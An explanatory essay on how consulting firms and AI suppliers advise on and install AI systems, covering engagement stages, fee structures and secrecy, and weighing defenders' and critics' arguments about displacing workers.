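# Consulting firms, AI deployment and the ethics of advising on automation that displaces workers

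## What consulting firms do when they advise on AI

Management consultancies advise the leaders of organisations on strategy, structure, costs and operations. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, companies and governments have increasingly hired them to help decide where to use artificial intelligence, and often to install it. A project may involve a few weeks of interviews and spreadsheets, or it may run for years while the consultancy's engineers rebuild a customer service or accounts department around an AI model. Some of this work removes jobs. The client's managers formally make that decision, and outsiders seldom learn what the consultancy recommended.

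Opinion on the practice divides roughly three ways. Defenders hold that consultants spread better methods and that workers share in the gains. Critics answer that consultants serve the managers who hire them, at workers' expense. Others doubt the technology more than the advisers, and argue that consultants oversell AI and employers use it as an excuse for cuts they wanted anyway. Judging between these positions requires knowing what the firms sell, how they charge, and what happens during an engagement.

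### The firms

McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and Bain are the best-known strategy firms. Their customers are chief executives and boards. *What Does Consulting Do?*, by the economists Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer (2025), lists their core services as corporate strategy, restructuring and operational improvement. The firms are influential but fairly small. BCG (2026) reported revenue of $14.4 billion for 2025 and 33,500 employees. *The strategy consulting industry in 2026*, from the industry blog StrategyU, reports that McKinsey had about 40,000 people in May 2025, down from about 45,100 at the end of 2023, and that BCG is the only strategy firm that discloses its numbers.

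The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) sell audit and tax services as well as consulting, and are several times larger than BCG. Deloitte's revenue was $74.5 billion in the year to May 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Deloitte technology growth slows amid AI shift* (2026). For the year to June 2026, the trade journalist Jason Bramwell reported revenue of $60.2 billion at PwC, in *PwC Global Revenue Exceeds $60 Billion in FY 2026*, and $57 billion at EY, in *EY Global Revenue Grows to $57 Billion in FY 2026*. KPMG usually publishes its figure in December. Much of this revenue comes from services other than consulting. Of the $53.2 billion that EY earned in fiscal 2025, audit and related work brought in $17.9 billion, consulting $16.4 billion, tax $12.7 billion and the strategy arm $6.2 billion, according to Consulting.us' *EY Global posts 4% growth to reach $53.2 billion in revenue*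 (2025). EY's consulting division alone is still bigger than the whole of BCG.

Systems integrators, such as Accenture and Capgemini, install technology and connect it to the systems a client already has. *Accenture CEO* (Fairfield, 2026) reports that Accenture's revenue reached $74.2 billion in the year to August 2026, and Morningstar's *Accenture PLC* profile lists 814,000 employees. Roughly half of Accenture's revenue comes from managed services, which are contracts to run part of a client's operations, such as payroll or technical support. These services brought in $9.4 billion in its latest quarter and consulting brought in $9.28 billion, according to *AI杀不死咨询公司* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 钛媒体. An integrator can therefore advise a client on a department, automate the department's work and then run the operations that remain.

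It is hard to establish how much of this work is AI work, because each firm defines the category for itself. BCG puts AI and technology services together at over 40% of its revenue. Bloomberg's *Boston Consulting Group Says AI Work Brought 25% of 2025 Revenue* (2026) gave a share for AI alone, but BCG's own release gives 25% as the year's *growth* in AI services, so the share could be a mistake and the broader figure is safer. Accenture used a narrower category, "advanced AI", which brought in $2.7 billion in fiscal 2025 from about 6,000 projects, according to Outlook Business' *Accenture's FY25 Revenue Up 7% YoY*. That was about 4% of the firm's revenue that year. These figures don't show that BCG does ten times as much AI work relative to its size, because a data-migration project might count at one firm and not at the other. EY (2025) reported 30% growth in AI-related revenue, but that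 doesn't show how large the revenue is. AI work is also becoming harder to separate from other work. Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, told investors in October 2026 that AI was "now embedded across all of our work".

### From advice to installation

Studying other people's jobs is the oldest part of consulting. In the 1890s the American engineer Frederick Taylor timed steelworkers with a stopwatch to find quicker ways of working, and in 1911 he published the method in *The Principles of Scientific Management*. James McKinsey founded his firm in 1926. Strategy became the prestigious product after the Second World War, and in the 2000s the large firms moved into installing technology and running outsourced operations, according to Quartz's *Consultants rule the Earth*. Clients encouraged this shift. Bijnens and colleagues cite work from 2013 on how clients had come to want help carrying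 out a plan as well as the plan itself.

AI has drawn consulting firms further into building systems, since a recommendation to "use AI in claims processing" is of little use until somebody connects a model to the claims. BCG now has a unit, BCG X, that builds AI systems and integrates them into clients' own systems. AI suppliers also do this work through forward-deployed engineers, who are employed by the supplier or one of its partners but sit inside the client's organisation and build and install systems there.

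Suppose an insurer's managers want a model to read incoming claims. A forward-deployed engineer sits with the people who process them and learns that policy numbers come in two formats, that one kind of claim always needs a telephone call, and that staff keep a private list of garages whose invoices deserve a second look. The engineer then connects the model to the claims database, limits what it may change, writes tests from old cases and corrects what fails. Unlike ordinary software suppliers, who mostly install a finished product, the engineer helps decide what the product should be, and so learns, often before the managers do, which tasks people will no longer perform.

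OpenAI set up a separate Deployment Company for this work in May 2026, starting with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists from Tomoro, a consultancy it was buying (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business have similar efforts. In August, IBM agreed to bring OpenAI-trained engineers into its own consulting arm. Mark Tauschek, an analyst interviewed in *IBM consultants will deploy OpenAI services* (Greiner, 2026), called such arrangements "table stakes", the least a consultancy needs to compete.

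In a 2026 interview with The Wall Street Journal, BCG's chief executive, Christoph Schweizer, described the AI suppliers' new units as a way to speed up adoption and "drive token usage" (a token is the unit of text by which suppliers charge for a model). BCG, by his account, helps clients reshape whole functions and retrain their people. The distinction looks less clear from outside. BCG X installs software, and OpenAI says its engineers redesign "critical workflows" with business leaders. Ward-Brennan (2026) reports in *Why consulting giants aren't quaking at Anthropic’s new AI venture* that Anthropic was adding its own advisory work by October.

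### One engagement, from sale to handover

An engagement is one paid project for one client, with an agreed scope, team and fee. When OpenAI launched the Deployment Company, it published an outline of a typical engagement. The engineers begin with a "focused diagnostic" of where AI could create the most value. They then select a small number of workflows with help from the client's leaders and operating teams. Finally, they design, build, test and deploy the systems, connecting OpenAI's models to the client's data, tools and controls. OpenAI names Tesco, Virgin Atlantic and the games company Supercell among the businesses for which Tomoro had done such work.

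This is a seller's account of the technical middle of the job. A consultancy usually also sells the project and makes a business case before anyone builds anything, and plans for the staff afterwards. Suppose the insurer above employs 200 people to process claims, at a full cost of $60,000 each, or $12 million a year.

A consulting project starts with a sale, in which a partner (a senior consultant who co-owns the firm and brings in clients) persuades an executive that there is a problem worth paying to solve. Bijnens and colleagues surveyed 37 current and former consultants, most of them senior, about what prompts clients to call. The most common trigger was redesigning the organisation (59%), followed by growth strategy (56%), then cost reduction and better operations (41% each). A project can have several triggers. The respondents said that firms rarely turn a prospective client away.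 The document that closes the sale sets the project's scope, which limits what the consultants can find. For example, a team told to cut the cost of claims by a quarter is unlikely to report that the department needs more people.

During the diagnosis, the consultants break jobs into tasks. They interview staff, watch them work and pull records from the claims and personnel systems, then estimate how many hours each task takes and whether a model could do it. Suppose they find that 40% of the department's hours go to tasks a model could do, and that checking the model's output would use up a quarter of the time saved. The net saving is 30% of all hours, which in a department of 200 equals the work of 60 people, or $3.6 million a year.

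The business case compares that saving with the system's costs. If the system costs $2 million to build and $600,000 a year to run, the insurer gains $3 million a year and recovers its outlay in eight months. But the insurer saves the full $3.6 million only if it ends up paying 60 fewer people than it otherwise would, whether it dismisses them, leaves vacancies empty or moves staff into posts that it would have filled from outside. If the same 200 people use the freed time to settle claims faster, customers may be better off, but the wage bill doesn't change. A business case that counts the full saving as cash therefore assumes 60 fewer jobs, often months before anyone in the department hears about it.

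The choice of AI supplier may come before every other step, although in principle it comes later and rests on comparing products against the client's needs. Tauschek expects companies to pick consultancies that work with the AI supplier they already favour. Consultancies have also joined the suppliers' sales networks. OpenAI's network has three tiers, and partners rise through them based on sales performance, technical skill, joint selling and deployment experience, according to *OpenAI Seeks ‘Both Large And Small’ Partners* (Haranas, 2026). OpenAI wanted 300,000 certified consultants by the end of 2026. Accenture expected its work with newer partners such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir to more than double within a year, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Sees Work With Biggest AI Partners More Than Doubling* (2026). A client that asks a firm in one of these networks for a neutral comparison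 should at least know which network the firm belongs to.

The next step is a pilot. One team tries the system on one type of claim for some weeks, while the consultants record the time per claim, the error rate and how often staff overrule the model. Pilots tend to overstate how well the system will perform, because the team is often a willing one, the engineers are in the room and difficult claims are handled elsewhere. If checking used up half of the time saved instead of a quarter, the insurer's estimated saving would fall from 60 posts to 40, and careful consultants would redo the business case.

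The job redesign and the headcount plan belong together, though different people often write them. The redesign sets out what work remains for a claims handler, for example, once the model reads the files, perhaps only disputed cases, or perhaps telephone calls as well. The headcount plan then gives the number of posts in each team by date, the severance costs and the legal steps. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, employers proposing redundancies above a certain number must consult workers' representatives before making them. OpenAI's outline has no stage for any of this. It ends with systems that teams use "reliably in day-to-day work" and leaves the client to decide how many people remain in those teams.

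At the handover, the client accepts the system and its technical staff take over the code and manuals. The consultants then leave, unless the client has signed a managed-services contract. Most strategy engagements are short. In Belgium, the median client paid one of the large strategy firms for no more than a year at a time. The effects on employment are disputed, and many would appear only after the engagement ended.

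The table shows the usual pattern in a large private company, though practice varies. In public bodies, tender rules and freedom-of-information laws can give outsiders access to some of the documents.

| Stage | Who usually decides | Who usually sees the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Sale | A senior executive, with the purchasing department on price | Those executives, purchasing staff and lawyers |
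| Diagnosis | A steering committee of client managers and senior consultants | The committee; staff supply the data but seldom read the findings |
| Business case | The finance chief, and the board for large sums | The executive team; the board gets a summary |
| Choice of supplier | The technology chief and the purchasing department | Technology, security and legal staff; each supplier knows its own bid |
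| Pilot | The executive who sponsors the project | The committee and the engineers; staff see the tool but often not the test it has to pass |
| Redesign of jobs | Heads of department, with human resources | Human resources and some line managers |
| Headcount plan | The executive team, on legal advice | The smallest circle of all, until consultation or announcement |
| Handover | The sponsor | The client's technical staff; the consultancy keeps its own working papers |

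The people who process the claims supply much of the information but make almost none of the decisions. The same would be true if the insurer's managers planned the reorganisation without help. The consultancy brings in outsiders who know how other insurers handled similar changes and who will leave afterwards.

### How consultants charge

Under an hourly fee, the client pays for the consultants' time, at rates that rise with seniority. If the team at the insurer costs $100,000 a week and stays for twelve weeks, the bill is $1.2 million, and the client pays for any extra time. A fixed fee sets one price for an agreed scope, so the consultancy bears the cost of an overrun and keeps the savings if it finishes early. Many contracts mix the two. The Business Insider report *AI is reshaping how McKinsey makes money* describes the traditional bill as depending on a project's scope and duration,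 with a portion tied to hours.

An outcome-based fee depends on a measured result, such as money saved. The insurer might pay $400,000 whatever happens, plus a quarter of the first year's net saving. The consultancy would then earn $1.15 million if the saving is the full $3 million, and $650,000 if it is $1 million. The saving is hard to measure because the parties have to agree on what the department would have cost without the project. Claims might have fallen anyway after a mild winter. So the contract has to specify a starting figure, a date and a method of measurement. The number of posts appeals to both sides as a measure because it is easy to count.

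AI gives consulting firms their own reason to move away from hourly billing. Their staff use the same tools they recommend, and a team that finishes in eight weeks instead of twelve loses a third of an hourly bill. The Miami Herald's *AI is forcing McKinsey, BCG, Bain to rethink consulting fees* links the change in pricing to this reduction. About a quarter of McKinsey's global fees were outcome-based by November 2025, according to Michael Birshan, who runs the firm's business in the UK, Ireland and Israel. Schweizer said the proportion at BCG was three quarters for the largest AI projects and "significantly less than a third" for other work. Neither figure means that the whole fee is at risk, and Birshan acknowledged that some fixed components remain. Variable fees are also not new, since Schweizer's first project as a partner had one.

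In the survey by Bijnens and colleagues, 39% of the consultants named cost reduction as a measure of success, compared with 26% for revenue growth and 23% for profit margins, and a notable share of projects had no formal measure. The survey is small and covers consulting in general, so it cannot show how success is measured in AI projects. It does suggest that fees tied to results will often depend on cost savings, in which case the adviser earns more as the measured savings grow.

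### Secrecy, and whose name is on the slides

Most large strategy firms are partnerships with no outside shareholders to inform, and they do not publish client lists. Clients announce engagements rarely and selectively. Bijnens and colleagues instead used Belgian value-added tax records, which list payments between businesses, to identify every Belgian company that paid one of the ten largest strategy firms between 2002 and 2023. The median client spent about €245,000 a year. The records show the size of each payment but not what the consultants advised, and almost all of the period came before the present wave of AI.

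A typical contract requires the consultancy to keep the client's information confidential, and often forbids the client to share the consultancy's work with third parties without permission. Both sides have ordinary reasons to agree to this. Consultants see prices, salaries and plans that a competitor would like to have, and another team at the same firm may be advising that competitor. News of job cuts can move a share price, and staff who learn of an unfinished plan may leave before the company has decided anything. But these terms also keep the consultancy's reasoning from the people it affects, and from anyone who wants to check later whether the forecast savings arrived.

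The examples that firms publicize are weak evidence of how their AI projects usually turn out. BCG named IBM, Reckitt and Foxconn as AI clients in its 2026 results, much as OpenAI named Tomoro's customers. Companies appear in such announcements when both the buyer and the seller expect to look good, so a project that failed, or that worked mainly by removing staff, is less likely to be announced.

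The consultancy's role can be just as hard to see within the client organisation. Consultants commonly prepare their slides in the client's own template, with the client's logo and no mention of who wrote them. This is partly for convenience, since the client has paid for the document and will keep editing it after the team leaves. A manager who has to defend a reorganisation to the board or the staff also wants it to look like management's own plan, and the consultancy does not want outsiders who never hired it to rely on its figures and later hold it responsible for them. Sometimes managers instead want a decision they already favour to look independent and necessary, which scholars call legitimation, and then the consultancy's name goes on the cover. Because the client usually decides whether the consultancy is named, a claims handler who is shown the plan for the department may be unable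 to tell who worked out that it needs 60 fewer people.

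## The case for the consultants

Defenders of consulting argue that much of the job loss from AI would happen without consultants, that companies manage it better with experienced help, and that workers and customers share in the gains. Each claim depends on a different fact about how companies behave, so some could be true even if others are false. Defenders don't usually deny that AI projects remove jobs, and BCG's own researchers expect AI to eliminate millions of jobs in the United States.

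### Better methods, and people to install them

The best-known argument is that consultants carry good methods from one firm to another. A manager who has worked at only one insurer may not know that its claims department is slow, let alone why. A consultant who has seen a dozen such departments can compare them. In *Reinventing Consulting*, the business author Fisk traces the rise of McKinsey, BCG and Bain to this scarcity of knowledge, because they had information, techniques and staff that most clients "could not reproduce internally".

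Suppose the consultancy advising the insurer has already installed claims models at three others, and learned that the models misread handwritten invoices from garages. It cannot pass on a rival's prices or files, but it can tell the engineers to test handwriting first, so the insurer avoids a mistake that another company has already made. Across an industry, sharing such lessons should help the weakest companies most. The Belgian study by Bijnens and colleagues found larger gains among clients that were less productive to begin with, and Princeton SPIA's *A First Look at the Value of Consultants* (2025) suggests that consulting may help close gaps between companies. But nobody assigned the consultants at random, and a company that hires them in a bad year might have recovered without them.

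AI weakens the original argument. Davison (2026) writes in *The insight economy is over* that clients used to pay premium rates to learn what their competitors were doing, and that AI has made such insight cheap. Defenders now put more weight on consultants' ability to get an organisation to change. Neely (2026), in *Consulting firms were never really selling slides*, summarises an essay by Rod Moshtagi and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who divide the value of consulting into analysis, judgment, coordination, credibility and accountability. AI is already very good at analysis, but a division head still has to accept a recommendation that shrinks their budget, and the board needs enough confidence to sign. Neely, writing from the client's side, adds that most executives knew this already: "The deck was rarely the point." The Financial Times columnist Robert Armstrong calls getting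 a company to carry out changes a "contact sport" that only humans can play (*Who needs consultants in the age of AI?*, 2026).

People who can deploy AI are scarce. *AI Will Reshape More Jobs Than It Replaces* (Emerson, Kropp and colleagues, 2026), BCG's main publication on the subject, calls a shortage of forward-deployed engineers, systems integrators and project managers "a key bottleneck". Mohamad Ali, the head of IBM Consulting, says that buying the software is not enough. He told Ward-Brennan (2026), in *IBM's consulting chief warns AI will 'implode' unprepared rivals*, that competitors had bought large quantities of AI licences and told their own staff to be productive, but "it didn't work". Ali was promoting IBM's alternative, but the difficulty he described is familiar.

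The knowledge-transfer argument succeeds only if clients end up using methods they would not soon have found themselves. The case for outside people also requires them to do the job faster or better than permanent staff with the same time and money, because a company's own managers can take part in Armstrong's contact sport too. If outsiders are faster or better, they also bring job cuts forward. A consultancy that calls its engineers indispensable cannot also claim that the same jobs would have disappeared just as quickly without them.

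### The client decides

Consultants make recommendations, but the decisions belong to managers, who answer to the law and to the company's owners, who can replace them. A consultancy has no such mandate. If it refused to estimate the cost of a lawful plan because it disliked the result, it would be putting its own preferences ahead of those of the people entitled to choose. The same defense appears in insiders' accounts of the firms, shortened to "execution, not policy".

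McKinsey's research arm describes the choice in similar terms. Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues (2025) write in *Agents, robots, and us* that business leaders must make "deliberate choices" about the pace and purpose of the change. When AI frees up staff time, a company can invest that time in its people and in more valuable work, or cut costs. Yee and colleagues expect most companies to do some of both.

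This argument works only if the client has a real choice, meaning its managers understand the analysis, have seen alternatives and could say no. The insurer's executives have more of a choice if the consultants price plans that remove 30 posts or none, as well as the plan that removes 60. Accountability to owners also gives staff only limited protection, since the owners may welcome the cuts. Moshtagi and Kapoor count accountability among the things clients pay consultants for, and a firm that charges for sharing responsibility can't easily tell displaced workers that all of it belongs to the client. Even if the client chooses freely, the adviser may still be morally responsible.

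### Competitors who automate

A company that keeps its old methods may lose customers to one that doesn't, and then lose more jobs than automation would have eliminated. Emerson and colleagues warn that companies that fail to rethink work "will see their competitors grow faster and more profitably". Many executives feel the same pressure. In Deloitte's survey for *2026 Global Human Capital Trends* (2026), seven in ten business leaders said their main competitive strategy for the next three years was to be fast and nimble.

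Suppose the insurer employs 1,000 people and its staff numbers rise and fall in proportion to its customers. Automating claims would cut 60 jobs. If the insurer refuses to automate, it loses no jobs at first, but it will lose more than 60 if a cheaper rival takes more than 6% of its customers. That is plausible in a trade where many customers compare prices every year.

The reasoning is sound for one company but weaker for workers as a group. Customers who leave still need insurance, so the rival has to hire, though it needs fewer people per customer. If every insurer automates, none of them gains an advantage, and the industry may employ fewer people. Consultancies add to the pressure they warn about, because one consultancy can sell similar systems to several competitors. The argument therefore holds only if rivals would automate without the consultancy's help, and soon enough to take significant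 business.

So far, companies have cut fewer jobs than they expected to. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026) reports that 32% of survey respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce headcount at their organisations, but a year later only 14% reported reductions and two-thirds saw little or no change. Employers that waited that year were probably in less danger than they feared, although rivals can use AI to win customers without dismissing anyone. The next year may be different, because 39% now expect cuts.

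Even the strongest argument from competitive necessity doesn't justify every job cut. BCG warns that companies that dismiss more people than AI can replace will lose productivity, knowledge and their best staff. It also tells leaders not to copy another company's cuts. A consultant who followed this advice would sometimes have to tell a client to cut fewer jobs.

### Assisting workers or replacing them

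The large firms say in their publications that AI will change far more jobs than it removes. BCG expects it to reshape 50% to 55% of US jobs within two to three years, and says that 10% to 15% could disappear in five years or more. McKinsey's researchers estimate that existing technology could in theory automate 57% of US working hours, 44% through software agents and 13% through robots. They stress that this measures technical potential and is "not a forecast of job losses", and they add that adoption may take decades.

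BCG's estimate starts with about 1,500 roles covering 165 million jobs. For each role, BCG estimates how much working time goes to tasks that AI could do. It sets aside roles below the average of 40% because it considers them less likely to face major disruption in the next four to five years. It sorts the rest into six categories, based on whether AI would work alongside people or replace them and whether customers would buy more if the product became cheaper.

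| BCG's category | Share of US jobs | Example | What BCG expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified | 5% | Software engineers | AI assists and demand grows; jobs hold steady or increase |
| Rebalanced | 14% | Content marketers | AI assists but demand is limited; similar headcount, different work |
| Divergent | 12% | Insurance sales agents | AI replaces routine work while demand grows; junior jobs shrink |
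| Substituted | 12% | Call centre representatives | AI replaces people and demand is fixed; net job losses |
| Enabled | 23% | Clinical assistants | Daily tasks change but people keep the core of the job |
| Limited exposure | 34% | Teachers | Little change |

If AI could do 60% of the work in a role with 100,000 jobs, BCG counts 60,000 of them as vulnerable when the role is in the substituted category. In a divergent role, growing demand can reduce that number to as few as 30,000. Across the economy, 10% to 15% of jobs is about 16 to 25 million, a loss BCG itself calls "considerable". The larger, more reassuring figure for "reshaped" jobs includes the 40,000 people left in the substituted role, so it counts a call centre worker who stays after most colleagues have gone.

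The firms expect replacement to be slow for practical reasons. A company that removes people from a process has to write down what they knew and decide who handles the exceptions. Greg Emerson, one of the BCG authors, said that full replacement was "much, much slower because the implementation is harder" (BCG's *The Impact of AI on Jobs*, 2026). But consultancies are paid to make implementation easier. The BCG estimate also assumes the AI capabilities of early 2026, and the report says it would have to be revisited if AI could consistently do open-ended work that needs judgment. The claim that AI mainly assists workers will hold only while employers still need people for that judgment.

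Staff surveys offer some support for the optimistic view. Eight in ten respondents to McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) said that AI had improved their own productivity. BCG's *AI at Work* (2026), a survey of almost 11,000 people, found that respondents were more likely to save time and enjoy their work at companies that redesigned work around AI than at those that only handed out tools. Such surveys cannot show how people whose jobs disappeared feel about the redesign.

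### Wages and prices

If each employee produces more, a company can raise wages, cut prices or keep the difference. Lower prices may bring in enough customers to protect jobs. If AI halves the labour needed to make a product but customers buy twice as much of it, the company needs as many people as before. BCG thinks demand for software could respond in this way. Demand for insurance claims handling probably wouldn't, since faster payouts don't cause drivers to have more accidents.

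Bijnens and colleagues provide the main evidence from economists. They found that average wages at Belgian clients rose by 2.7%, and judged their results "more in line with a productivity-enhancing view of consulting" than with one in which consultants help owners take income from workers, as The Irish Times' *Are consultants really an utter waste of time and money?* reports. They could not rule out that part of the rise came from changes in who worked there. BCG, however, expects AI to put upward pressure on wages in amplified roles, which make up 5% of jobs, and downward pressure in substituted roles, which make up 12%.

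Many accounts of shared gains leave out what happened to prices, pay and jobs, as one of McKinsey's case studies shows. A utility with more than seven million support calls a year introduced AI agents that now take about 40% of them and resolve over 80% of those without a person, or roughly a third of all calls. The average cost per call fell by about half and customer satisfaction rose by six percentage points. Customers clearly benefited, but the case study gives no figures for their bills, or for the pay and number of call centre staff. The argument that gains are shared through wages and prices depends on those figures. For that to happen, competition has to force prices down, or workers have to be scarce or organised enough to claim a share.

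### Retraining, and the adviser in the room

The firms largely agree on retraining. Emerson and colleagues want employers to plan new roles and support for affected staff "alongside automation initiatives", and to keep entry-level routes open for young workers. Mercer's *Reinvent for a human advantage* (2026) recommends "continuously replanning, reskilling and redeploying talent". McKinsey's *A new year's resolution for leaders* describes reskilling as teaching people to use AI tools and strengthening skills such as critical thinking, quality control and coaching, rather than making everyone an AI engineer. For junior staff, McKinsey (2026) proposes apprenticeships in which both AI and human managers give feedback. Employers would need to give feedback more often, since more than half of the employees in a McKinsey survey of ten countries received formal feedback once a year at most.

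Most of this is sensible, but it helps mainly the people who stay. A claims handler who learns to check a model's output benefits only if the insurer needs another checker. BCG doesn't estimate how many people in shrinking roles could move, what their new jobs would pay or who would fund their training. It also advises leaders to tell staff that, if they learn new skills, AI in most roles will be about "value creation, not displacement", although its own analysis predicts fewer jobs for call centre representatives.

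A consultant inside the project may still be able to improve its terms. Suppose about 20 people leave the insurer's claims department voluntarily each year. If the insurer stops replacing them, it can cut 60 posts in three years without dismissing anyone. The consultant can also make a business case for moving slowly, because BCG warns that starting with the most replaceable roles may demoralise everyone else. But if departures are spread evenly, the slower schedule reduces the insurer's wage savings over the three years from $10.8 million to $5.4 million. In the first year the savings would only cover the system's running costs, so the consultancy's outcome-based fee would fall from $1.15 million to $400,000.

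Consultants' involvement helps workers if they argue for a slower automation schedule, if clients sometimes accept it, and if whoever replaced them would have argued less hard. The firms' publications show their general recommendations, but their advice to a particular client normally stays confidential. A consultancy that talked an employer out of dismissals would therefore struggle to prove it, and one that never tried could claim to have done the same.

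## The case that consultants serve management at workers' expense

Critics say a consultancy would seldom argue an employer out of dismissals because the employer's managers pay the bill. Garrison Lovely, who worked at McKinsey for about a year and a half, builds on this point in *McKinsey & Company*, an essay Current Affairs published anonymously in 2019. He argues that consultants leave out options their clients would dislike, give executives cover for layoffs, and spread the same cuts from one company to the next. He identified himself as the essay's author in *Confessions of a McKinsey Whistleblower* (2023), which also describes his work for New York's Rikers Island jail and the US immigration service.

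### What stays off the table

Managers hire management consultants, and Lovely thinks this limits what the consultants can recommend. He writes that a team looking for savings may examine everything except executive bonuses. This can happen without anyone falsifying a number, because a partner and an executive set the limit when they agree on the project's scope.

At the insurer in the earlier example, a model would save 30% of the claims department's hours. The consultants translate that into 60 fewer posts. The same saving could cut the working week of all 200 handlers from 40 hours to 28 at full pay, or let the insurer cut 30 posts and give the remaining 170 people a week of about 33 hours. The first of these alternatives would save nothing on wages and the second half as much as cutting 60 posts, so the insurer's managers have little reason to ask for either and the consultants have little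 reason to price them. Their analysis can therefore be accurate but leave out the option the handlers would have chosen.

Lovely also disputes the claim that the client alone decides. The McKinsey teams he describes presented several options but put their favourite first, with the best evidence behind it, and sometimes marked it as preferred. This is one former employee's recollection of one firm, but it is plausible.

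Consultants do sometimes analyze executive pay, when executives want it to rise. In the 1950s the McKinsey consultant Arch Patton found that workers' wages had grown faster than managers' pay, and he built a business helping executives justify higher salaries. When asked in the 1980s how he felt about his legacy, he answered, "Guilty." According to figures Lovely cites, American chief executives earned 20 times as much as a typical employee in 1965 and 286 times as much in 2015, but consultants are only one of many possible causes of that rise.

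He doesn't blame callous staff for this. His colleagues leaned left and could decline projects they objected to. But a partner could still take the client if enough other consultants were willing, so one consultant's refusal mostly changed who did the work.

### Cover for layoffs

Consultants can lend legitimacy to cuts that managers already favour. Lovely makthe stronger claim that outsiders with data give executives cover to do things they "may not have done otherwise". If an executive had already decided on the cuts, the consultants' report changes how the decision looks and perhaps how much anyone resists it. The report causes job losses only if, without it, the executive would have hesitated or cut fewer posts.

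Replying to Lovely in September 2023, the conservative magazine National Review said McKinsey's consultants often endorse brutal cuts that a client "was planning anyway". This description is harsh, but it implies that the firm causes fewer layoffs than Lovely thinks. Lovely admits that some companies would not have survived without mass layoffs, but says that executives at many others never considered the alternatives. He cites Procter & Gamble, a McKinsey client that cut 13,000 jobs while its chief executive denied that the restructuring was a sign of trouble.

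His oldest example is from 1935, when James McKinsey left the firm he had founded to run one of its clients, the Chicago department store company Marshall Field. McKinsey made the cuts he had recommended as a consultant, and 1,200 employees lost their jobs in what became known as "McKinsey's purge". The firm was therefore advising clients to dismiss people in its first decade. But this is a poor example of consultants shielding managers from blame, because McKinsey ran the company himself and everyone knew he was responsible. He also made the cuts during the Great Depression, when another manager might have made similar ones.

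In his 2013 history, *The Firm*, the journalist Duff McDonald wrote that "it may not be too far off the mark" to call McKinsey "the impetus for more layoffs than any other entity in corporate history". Critics often repeat this line. Lovely keeps McDonald's qualification, but The New Republic's *Escape from McKinseyland* drops it. Neither article gives a count of layoffs, and the firm's secrecy would make one very hard to produce.

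### Benchmarks

Consultancies owe part of their early growth to the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which stopped American banks from advising companies on how to reorganise themselves. Lovely cites the historian Christopher McKenna, who found that New Deal laws also kept executives from sharing information through cartels and trade associations, so they turned to consultants to learn what other companies were doing. According to Lovely, McKinsey now has benchmarks for almost everything and sells clients their competitors' methods as anonymous "best practices".

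He connects this to "mimetic isomorphism", the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell's term for how organisations facing uncertainty copy others that look successful, and so grow more alike. After the Second World War, McKinsey helped many large European companies adopt the decentralised structure of American ones. It was hard to tell whether that structure explained the American companies' success, since their competitors' factories were in ruins.

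A benchmark can keep pushing staff numbers down even when nobody invents a better method. Suppose five insurers employ 100, 90, 80, 70 and 60 people for every million claims, an average of 80. A consultancy advises the two insurers above the average to cut to 80, and they do. The average falls to 74, so the three insurers now at 80 receive the same advice. If this continues, all five end up close to 60. At each step the consultants can truthfully say that competitors manage with fewer people, although those competitors may have made their cuts on the same consultants' advice.

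This sometimes spreads good practice, as defenders would say, but whether it does depends on why the leanest insurer needs only 60 people. If it has better software, the others can buy the software and their customers lose nothing. If it sells simpler policies or keeps claimants waiting, the others are copying its staffing level without the conditions that made it possible. A consultant who has worked inside the leanest insurer may know the reason, but the handlers who lose their jobs see at most the benchmark.

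### Chiang's comparison with AI

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang applies Lovely's argument to AI in a 2023 New Yorker essay, "Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?" He takes the phrase "capital's willing executioners" from the title of Lovely's essay and asks how to keep AI, which suppliers market as a way to cut costs, from serving the same role. The security expert Schneier (2023) reproduces the central passage of Chiang's essay in *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI*.

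Chiang argues that an AI system that does exactly what people ask, which many researchers hope to build, could still do as much harm as McKinsey, even if it repeatedly checks that it has understood its instructions, because the instructions may be harmful. He also does not think it would help to build AI that offers only socially beneficial solutions. A consulting firm with that policy would lose the largest companies to McKinsey, whose advice does more for shareholders, and those companies would choose their AI the same way.

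Chiang also argues that consultants and AI help managers deflect blame. Managers who hire consultants can say they followed expert advice, and managers who use AI can say they followed the algorithm, even though they commissioned it. The law professor Daniel Solove similarly writes in a review, *Cory Doctorow’s The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Life After AI* (2026), that talk of AI as a monster that might escape control hides the people who create and deploy it.

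The consultancy and the model are most alike in how much power the buyer has over them. The insurer's managers choose both, decide what each will work on, and can replace either if they dislike the results. Staff are also in a similar position with both, since they can rarely question the consultants who wrote a slide or inspect the data behind a model's estimate.

The comparison between AI and consultancies fails because a consultancy advises managers on replacing workers, while a model that processes claims also does the workers' job. The model can therefore displace people even if no executive ever uses it as an excuse. The argument that managers use consultants to deflect blame also explains less about AI, because a model gives them less cover. Clients pay consultancies partly for credibility, which a consultancy has because it has a reputation to lose and could, in principle, refuse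 to endorse a plan. A manager can keep rewording a question until a model agrees, and a sensible board knows this. Consultants can also resign, testify or, like Lovely, write about their work. Their firm can pay for its mistakes, as McKinsey did when it agreed to pay nearly $600 million over its advice to opioid makers.

AI models are also cheap enough for almost any union, whereas few unions could afford McKinsey. Staff representatives at the insurer could use one to test the assumption that checking the output of the insurer's model will take only a quarter of the time saved. They would first need to see the business case, which managers usually keep to themselves. Cheap AI therefore reduces managers' advantage in expertise but leaves staff without the information managers hold.

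Chiang's prediction that companies will buy the more profitable system holds only where the law leaves them that choice. A duty to consult staff before redundancies, for example, applies whichever consultant or model drew up the plan.

### Losing the ability to do without consultants

Chiang and Lovely both assume that consultants are good at serving shareholders. The economist Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington are more skeptical in *The Big Con* (2023), which describes the industry's success as a confidence trick in which consultancies create an illusion of objective expertise and clients grow dependent on them. In their account, consultancies act as advisers, as legitimators and as outsourcers that do the client's work. Outsourcing does the most lasting damage, because people learn a job by doing it. A ministry that hires outsiders for every difficult project never develops its own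 ability, so it has to hire them again.

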